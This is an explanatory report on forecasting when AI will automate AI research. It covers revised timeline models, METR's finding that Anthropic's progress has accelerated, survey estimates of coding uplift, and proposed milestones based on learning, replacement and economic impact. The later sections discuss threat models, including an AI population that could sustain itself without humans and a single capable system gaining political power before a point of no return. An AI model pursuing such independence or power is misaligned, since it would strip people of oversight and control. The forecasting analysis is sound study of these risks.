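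In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reduced its reliance on time horizons, partly because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. It added two other ways to estimate when AC will arrive. One uses the revenue of the leading AI developer, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. The preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

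The forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a five-month doubling time for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so AC arrives around May 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat encouraging, but the forecasters concede they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

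Uplift is a better guide than time horizons to whether poor learning matters for research, because it already reflects any hours engineers lose re-explaining a project to a model that has forgotten it. But growth in uplift could still slow later, once AI does everything else quickly and re-explaining takes up most of the engineers' time.

The August version also accounts for the time needed to train new models, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. If training takes three months, research can benefit from at most four successive generations a year, however good the ideas are. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, gave a 25% chance that steps missing from the forecasting model would lengthen the time from AC to TED-AI to at least six months.

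Less than three months later, METR's study of Anthropic changed the forecasts again. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it historically was. Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. The group now expects SAR in 2027, and gives these dates for it from different methods:

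| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extending the rise in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

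These methods are less independent than the table suggests, because most rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. Keeping only the matching simulations is especially risky because it selects a small, extreme minority. If 1.7 is too high, this method discards the simulations closest to the truth. The date also moves later if the simulations must match an additional estimate of 1.2 for May.

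### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, wanted to know how much these forecasts depend on the AI Futures Model's complexity. His *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published by METR in February 2026, uses a model with eight parameters instead of 33. Kwa was particularly worried about one of the 33, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing that parameter alone could move the forecast for AC from 2028 to 2049.

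His model describes how fast AI software becomes more efficient:

yearly rate of improvement = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ ÷ S^β

L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, C is computing power and S is the efficiency already achieved. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so automation multiplies their effort on each by 1 ÷ (1 − f), as in Davidson's lower bound. The exponent α sets how much extra labour helps, ζ sets how much extra computing power helps, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder.

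Kwa made three assumptions that should push the date later: that AI never automates quite 100% of research, that being excellent at some tasks can't make up for being slow at others, and that AI's abilities accelerate only because research gets faster. He also left out superhuman research taste. He assumed that AI had automated between 25% and 50% of AI research in January 2026 and that software was becoming five times as efficient each year. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032, and in most simulations research output by 2035 is between 300 and 3,000 times its starting level.

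Automation provides only part of that increase. With α at 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, multiplying the effort on each remaining task by 100 raises research output only about 2.5 times. Most of the rest comes from growth in computing power, which Kwa takes as given, at 2.6 times a year until 2029 and at a slower rate after that.

The date depends most on β and on how much more capable AI must become to automate further tasks. Kwa's range for the increase in effective compute needed to go from automating 50% of research tasks to 99% is about 1,000 times to about 240 million times, or 3.0 to 8.4 orders of magnitude. This gap is almost as uncertain as Davidson's for the whole economy. At the growth rates Kwa assumes for early 2026, crossing it would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years.

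Kwa built the model in about 15 hours and doesn't put much weight on the exact date. His more important result is that AI research can speed up enormously in a model that includes neither an Automated Coder nor superhuman taste. But the model still needs an estimate of task coverage, though only for AI research. Kwa lists the link between effective compute and the automation of real tasks as one of the two main uncertainties.

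### Would automated research produce better learning?

Kokotajlo accepts that continual learning and data efficiency may be real weaknesses of current AI, but argues that AI research could speed up dramatically anyway. Much larger versions of current systems, trained on far more varied and longer tasks, might do all or nearly all AI research by using the substitutes for continual learning discussed earlier. With so much more research going on, discoveries such as human-level continual learning would soon follow.

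This argument is a serious problem for anyone who expects takeoff to begin only after AI can learn as humans do, and it changed Patel's mind. It assumes that AI systems that learn poorly can do the research, and that the research will soon find better ways to learn. Each premise needs separate support.

A research project can learn something without any of its researchers changing, which weakens one objection to the first premise, that no amount of training can supply answers nobody yet knows. One copy of a model can run an experiment and write up the result, and another can read it the next day. Much of AI research also gives quick and clear results, and models already learn well within a session under those conditions.

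Notes are less likely to replace the judgement people build up over years about which ideas deserve a month of computing time. AI had not replaced it by October. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR found AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks independently. But people can supply that judgement for now, so research can speed up a good deal before AI has it.

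The second premise is weaker. Faster research doesn't speed up every discovery equally, and experiments on lasting learning may be slow. If a new method is supposed to help a model improve at a job over six months, the most direct test takes six months, however many copies run at once. Researchers could use shorter, simulated jobs instead, but they would then have to check whether success in them carries over to real work.

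A shortage of chips could also hold research back. Lifland expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move towards research that needs less computing power, which would ease the shortage. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was.

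Data may be a bigger obstacle than either. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of published methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, while newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The models were tiny by current standards and the tests easy, so the ratio may differ at the frontier. AI researchers can filter old data and write new data, but they can't easily obtain the unrecorded knowledge of an experienced restaurant owner. The AI Futures Model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Lifland guesses that modelling data separately would lengthen timelines a bit.

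None of this rules out Kokotajlo's conclusion. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects that AI could help bring a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. These might include better learning, but nobody knows how many breakthroughs away better learning is. It is much safer to assume that automated research would make AI more capable than to assume it would fix this weakness quickly.

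### How much AI speeds up research now

Estimates of AI's present effect on the people who build it vary enormously:

| Estimate | Speed-up | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study of software developers | 1.04 to 1.2 | people who expect AI to help are less willing to take part, which lowers the result |
| Anthropic staff, using a model from September 2025 | 1.25 (median) | asked only 30 of the heaviest users |
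| Anthropic staff, using Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4 (average) | self-reported |
| Polls of Anthropic staff, October 2026 | up to 12 | people answered with little thought |

METR (2026), in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and cited its own research on how badly people judge their own speed-up. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks what question staff were given in the April survey and how long they spent answering it.

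Kokotajlo thinks the trend is useful even if the levels are too high. Uplift minus 1 rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, more than three doublings, and a constant exaggeration would not produce that rise. This is a fair point, but the two surveys covered different groups, and staff may also have become more enthusiastic between them.

Code output is easier to count, and Anthropic reported that its staff were producing eight times as much code as before. Kwa argued that this implies researchers are more than twice as productive overall. If they used to spend half their time coding, and coding and other work can partly replace each other, the factor is the square root of eight, or 2.8. If other work were a strict bottleneck, a sensible team would at most double its code, because it could use no more. So either the bottleneck isn't strict, or much of the code is of little use. One reader of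 Kwa's note said that his team now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

METR's assessment of Anthropic avoids many of these problems by measuring how fast the models improve. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). EconoTimes reports that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

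A rival explanation involves no help from AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed that year, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI agents with that speedup, since they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their progress also roughly doubled in speed, so Anthropic may just have got the same boost from reinforcement learning a year later. METR, which saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist could not, thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of what would let outsiders choose between the two explanations.

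If METR is right, AI's contribution is large. Research also needs chips, so making progress 1.7 times as fast takes far more than making staff 1.7 times as productive. Even with α at 0.35, the top of Kwa's range, labour would have to rise about 4.6-fold to have that effect by itself. Either the staff who reported a factor of 4 in April were exaggerating less than their critics thought, or AI is helping in ways other than adding labour, or METR has overestimated AI's contribution.

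The feedback loop has therefore probably started, though it isn't yet dominant. At 1.7 times the old pace, AI accounts for 0.7 ÷ 1.7, or 41%, of the progress that people and AI make together, just short of Bostrom's crossover, the point at which AI supplies most of the effort. In the AI Futures Model, takeoff runs from AC to superintelligence and hasn't begun, because Anthropic still depends on people for its most important training work. The estimate doesn't directly measure whether AI has reached Davidson's threshold of 20% of all cognitive tasks.

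### Tests of research taste

If taste decides how fast takeoff goes after AC, tests of taste could give earlier warning than tests of coding. Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in August that put Claude Opus 5 level with "expert humans" at research taste. The results led Lifland to raise his estimate of how quickly taste improves, and led Halstead to expect AC sooner as well.

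The tests used tasks with checkable answers. This suits much of AI research, where an experiment either lowers the loss or doesn't, but it excludes decisions whose value becomes clear only years later, such as whether to keep working on a new learning method that looks unpromising. METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed, which suggests that models' taste is still much weaker where nobody can check the answer quickly. If models have human-level taste only for checkable choices, AI could speed up improvements to current methods while people still have to choose which new methods to pursue.

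### The fall in pretraining loss

Data on OpenAI's pretraining provide a measure of progress that doesn't rely on people's impressions of their own productivity. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the log-perplexity of 13 models the company has trained since GPT-3.5. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall about 2% a year and now falls about 14%.

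One would expect such a change if AI had begun to improve the way developers train AI, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human research and then used the computing power it had accumulated. The largest training runs usually take three or four months, so five or six months was enough time for the later improvements. gw doesn't claim to know that this explanation is true, only that any alternative has to explain the change better.

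Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes models useful. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. The gap was largely due to reinforcement learning.

So far, broader measures, including the ECI and a similar index, show no break matching the sudden change in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) covers a METR note of 5 December on this mismatch. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could hide an improvement in the underlying model. METR gave the note less review than its usual reports.

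The loss data therefore show a much larger change than METR's study of Anthropic, but are weaker evidence that AI research has begun to drive takeoff. The next few models should help distinguish the explanations. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the fall in loss should slow once the backlog is gone. If AI is now finding many of the improvements, the fall should stay steep, or get steeper, through 2027.

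## Milestones that take learning into account

Forecasters who distrust task coverage can choose from several other milestones, and their choice can determine whether they count AGI as having already arrived. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) applied different kinds of definition to the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition based on performance supported the claim. Definitions based on a profile of mental abilities or on efficient learning did not, and the claim could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, so these results are tentative.

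### Coverage at several preparation times

The smallest change would be to keep task coverage but report it for several preparation times, such as none, a month and a year. The fast learner starts with 5 of the economy's 100 tasks and masters ten more a month. The broad performer starts with 90 and learns nothing in use. Their results would be:

| System | No preparation | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
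| Fast learner on day 0 | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Broad performer on day 0, unaided | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Broad performer a year later, unaided | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Broad performer a year later, if its developer retrains it | 81% | 81% | 90% |

The last two rows assume that a tenth of tasks change each year, and that retraining takes more than a month and adds nine-tenths of the new tasks. They differ only in who does the preparation, so a forecaster should report a system's own learning separately from the work people do on it. Kriuk (2026) argues in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* that people easily overlook this work, since choosing a prompt or deciding which documents a model should retrieve also adapts the model. Kriuk would measure progress by how few such choices people have to make, but a system that needs none could still take years to learn a job.

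A month's preparation is much easier to observe than a year's. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were released two and a half months apart. At that pace, a tester could finish a one-month trial before the next model arrived, but a one-year trial would end almost five models later. In one of his forecasts for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates when AI will be able to take over manufacturing and other physical work. He allows a brief period for repurposing robots and factories, and assumes that AI itself does not improve during that time.

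This method's main weakness is that it gives several dates instead of one. The fast learner reaches 50% coverage in month 4.5 with no preparation, in month 3.5 with a month's preparation, and on day 0 with a year's. Someone still has to decide which date matters, but two forecasters who disagree could check whether preparation time is the reason.

### Time to competence

A more direct measure is how much time and money a system needs to reach a professional standard at a job it has not seen before. Testers could choose the jobs after the developer finished training the system. They would give the system and a group of new hires the same instructions, tools and supervision, and record when each consistently met the standard. A second test a few weeks later would show whether each had kept the skill.

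*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) follows part of this design. More than 50 professionals helped write 120 series of five assignments, covering 89 roles in fields from finance to healthcare. An agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next, and later assignments build on things it could have learned earlier, such as a user's preferences. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent can save notes and skills. In one version of the exam, the agent also gets feedback after a failed attempt and may try once more. The best agent, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the series.

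These two scores don't show whether the agent was learning. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment would pass 46% of them and finish 24% of the series, close to Opus 5's scores. Opus 5 may have learned just enough to keep up with harder assignments, or it may have learned nothing while the difficulty stayed the same. To find out, testers could start it on the fourth assignment with and without its notes from the first three. They wouldn't need to write new material, because the exam lets them begin a series at any point.

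*The Agent's First Day* (2026) describes a simulated workplace where agents are trainees who must manage several tasks at once and find missing information. Leading agents struggled with uncertainty and continual learning, and did much worse on their own than with a person guiding them. The test covers only a few kinds of agent, and its tasks depend on one another less than tasks in real work do.

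A useful result would need separate measures of time, computing power and mistakes, because employers pay for each of them. A single number, like the count of moves in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), would not be enough. For example, a system that learns in a day but ruins a thousand orders while learning may be worse than one that takes a month with few mistakes.

Time to competence can also mislead because copies of a system can learn in parallel. The fast learner masters a task every three days. A system that needed six months per task, but had a separate copy learn each one, would look 60 times worse by this measure, yet it would reach full coverage three and a half months sooner. A forecaster therefore also needs to know how many copies can learn at once and whether they can share what they learn.

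### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the goal of AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which is AI that can learn to outdo people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure SAI by how fast it acquires new skills. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is one of the paper's four authors.

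Some researchers argue that existing definitions of AGI are impossible to achieve, inconsistent or impossible to test. Definitions that cover every computable task are impossible to achieve, because a system with finite resources would have almost nothing to spend on each of infinitely many tasks. Definitions of general intelligence based on human abilities are inconsistent, because people are specialists. For example, Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the greatest chess player ever, but a program that beats him is not particularly hard to write. OpenAI's definition, which refers to most economically valuable work, is impossible to test because it would require benchmarks for an ever-growing set of tasks.

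Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had objected to the claim that people are specialists, arguing that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with realistic limits on all three, people can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Forecasters have good reason to side with Goldfeder and colleagues, because the ability to learn anything eventually can't be dated without a time limit on the learning.

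Their first two objections only slightly weaken the case for task coverage, however. Covering a finite list of work that people already do is not impossible, and a milestone can be useful even if "general" is the wrong word for it. The objection about testing is stronger, but it also applies to SAI. Nobody can test how fast a system learns every possible task, so testers would have to sample tasks, as they do for coverage. Goldfeder and colleagues also don't specify which tasks count as useful or how fast a system must learn to qualify, so nobody can forecast when SAI will arrive.

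It is also unclear who has to do the adapting. They expect specialised systems to beat general ones, and one of their main examples is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But people designed and trained AlphaFold to do this. A company that could build such specialists very quickly might satisfy the definition without having any system that learns well.

### Tests of replacement

Instead of measuring tasks or learning, a forecaster can estimate how much the work still depends on people. Cotra does this in *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, a 2026 post on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She defines three levels:

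| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | with all the people gone, AI could still make some progress |
| Parity | losing the AI would slow the work more than losing all the people |
| Supremacy | the work would go faster without the people |

Farming hasn't reached adequacy, because yields would fall by 100% without people, even though they would probably fall by well over 90% without machines. Chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner can only hinder the computer. Cotra applies the levels to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants, and this gives six milestones. The Automated Coder milestone is a similar test for programming alone.

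In Greenblatt's version of parity, the company loses its recent AI and goes back to the AI of 2020. In spring 2026, his median date for parity in AI research was early 2031, and Cotra's was early 2030. For AI production, Cotra's median was mid-2032 and Greenblatt's was late 2034, though his was for a harder milestone that included winning wars. These forecasts predate METR's October finding that AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic, so their dates may now be too late.

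Cotra warns that changing the definition can easily double or triple the time to a forecaster's median date. Greenblatt's forecast is less sensitive to the exact level of replacement. He gave a 30% chance of parity in AI research by the end of 2028, and about 26% for a stricter milestone at which firing everyone would slow research by only 5%.

He also points out that subtracting one milestone's published median date from another's tends to overestimate the length of takeoff. His median dates for parity and for TED-AI, which matches top experts in almost everything, are about three and a half years apart. Yet he expects the step between them to take only about 1.75 years if parity arrives before 2035. The medians are further apart than the events are likely to be because each date has some chance of being very late.

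Cotra expects adequacy in AI research to pass unnoticed because no company will fire its researchers to see what happens. A company could try a smaller experiment, leaving AI to run one project alone while people run another without AI. The result would depend on how long the experiment lasted. AI might do well for a week by following plans that people had already made, then get stuck in the second month. The longer people stay away, the more unfamiliar problems the AI has to solve, so a long experiment tests learning even though nobody measures it separately.

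Another weakness of parity is that research can reach it without any improvement in AI. Suppose losing the people would slow research by 90% and losing the AI would slow it by 60%. If the staff then forget how to work without AI, so that losing it would slow research by 95%, research has reached parity even though the models haven't changed.

Cotra's most demanding test covers physical work too. In a January post on Planned Obsolescence, she defined a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. Whether AI meets this test depends on how widely people have deployed AI and robots, which she considers an advantage. She expects companies to automate AI production as soon as they can, and thinks anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future.

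In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, while Timothy Lee, a journalist who covers AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20. Much of Lee's case is about robots, which are still clumsy and wear out quickly. He also doubts that AI would have the necessary knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks.

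Cotra suggests two ways AI could acquire what those workers know. Developers might train AI on it because doing so would be profitable, or AI might become good enough at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. She expects some of each. A fast learner could therefore reach self-sufficiency, and so could a broad performer with sufficiently wide training, at least for a while. But the milestone comes very late, and Cotra says nobody should wait for it before putting safeguards in place.

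### Tests of impact

Economic growth is closer to what Karnofsky meant by transformative AI. Kokotajlo's 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* discusses two well-known milestones based on growth. Cotra described transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, suggested calling takeoff slow if world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year.

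Kokotajlo thinks forecasters should care most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two may need different capabilities and take different lengths of time. AI has to be cheaper than a great many workers to speed up the world economy, and companies have to build factories and displace established rivals. One very clever system might be enough to gain political power, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run.

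As a historical precedent, he notes that European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas by 1700, but world economic growth only really picked up around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this analogy, and he allows that growth could also speed up years before the point of no return.

One objection is that AI can be useful in far more ways than it can be disastrous, so it should speed up growth somewhat before it causes a disaster. Kokotajlo replies that growth might not visibly speed up until AI automates roughly 30% of human tasks, and that by then AI might also be able to cause a disaster in at least one way. This is a good reason not to use GDP as an alarm, but it doesn't rule out using GDP to check afterwards whether AI has transformed the economy. Kokotajlo accepts that the market value of leading AI projects would be a better early signal, since investors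 don't have to wait for factories to be built.

### Dates for the two imagined systems

| Milestone | Fast learner | Broad performer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% coverage, no preparation | month 4.5 | day 0 |
| Learns an unseen task within a month | day 0 | never by itself |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | day 0, if it can learn to surpass the best people | never by itself |
| Adequacy across the whole economy | month 9.5 at the earliest | never by itself, if any missing task is essential |
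| Much faster economic growth | after businesses adopt it | after businesses adopt it |

The broad performer shows how much a test of replacement can differ from a test of impact. By Davidson's lower bound, this system could raise world output at least tenfold. But if even one of the ten tasks it can't do is essential, production would stop without people, so the system would still not reach adequacy. If businesses adopted it steadily over ten years, the economy would grow by about 26% a year and double every three years, which would be obvious in economic statistics. The fast learner, in contrast, could go from 5% coverage to 100% before statisticians had published growth figures for the year.

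### The case against learning-based milestones

A learning milestone still involves the difficulties of choosing and weighting tasks, because people can observe learning only through performance on tasks. Testers have to decide which jobs to include, what standard to apply and how much to spend. They will also tend to choose jobs that are easy to mark. Each of the 16,125 marking criteria in *Continual Learning Exam* has a single unambiguous answer. This makes the marking fairer but excludes much of what Patel wanted his video editor to learn, such as what his audience would enjoy.

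Prior knowledge also affects the results. A nurse will learn a paramedic's job faster than an accountant will, and a model will learn an "unseen" job faster if its training included similar ones. Developers can also train models for the test, and *Continual Learning Exam* even suggests using its assignments for training. A model trained on them might become a better learner in general or only better at exams of this kind, and its score alone would not show which. Testers could use jobs that didn't exist when the model was trained, but few such jobs appear each year, and most of them resemble older ones.

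Even an AI system that can learn may have little effect if nobody uses that ability. A hospital might not allow a system to retain what it learns from patients, and an insurer might want every copy to treat claims in the same way. Drexler argues that fixed systems are easier to predict, which gives companies a reason to switch learning off after they have tested a model. AI would then reach the learning milestone years before the economy changed. AI can also become able to do tasks long before companies deploy it to do them, but wages give a rough measure of what those tasks are worth, while nobody knows how much world output would rise if AI learned new jobs twice as fast.

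Forecasters also have very little past data on how quickly models learn jobs. Suppose one model takes 12 months to learn a typical job, and a model released six months later takes six. If the time keeps halving every six months, it will fall to a week in a little over two years. But if the second model's true figure was nine months, the same extrapolation gives more than six years, and if it was four months, about 16 months. METR can fit a trend to the time horizons of many successive models, whereas *Continual Learning Exam* dates only from October 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is not much older, and GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score leaves no room to measure further progress. A usable trend would need results from several more generations of models on a test hard enough to last that long.
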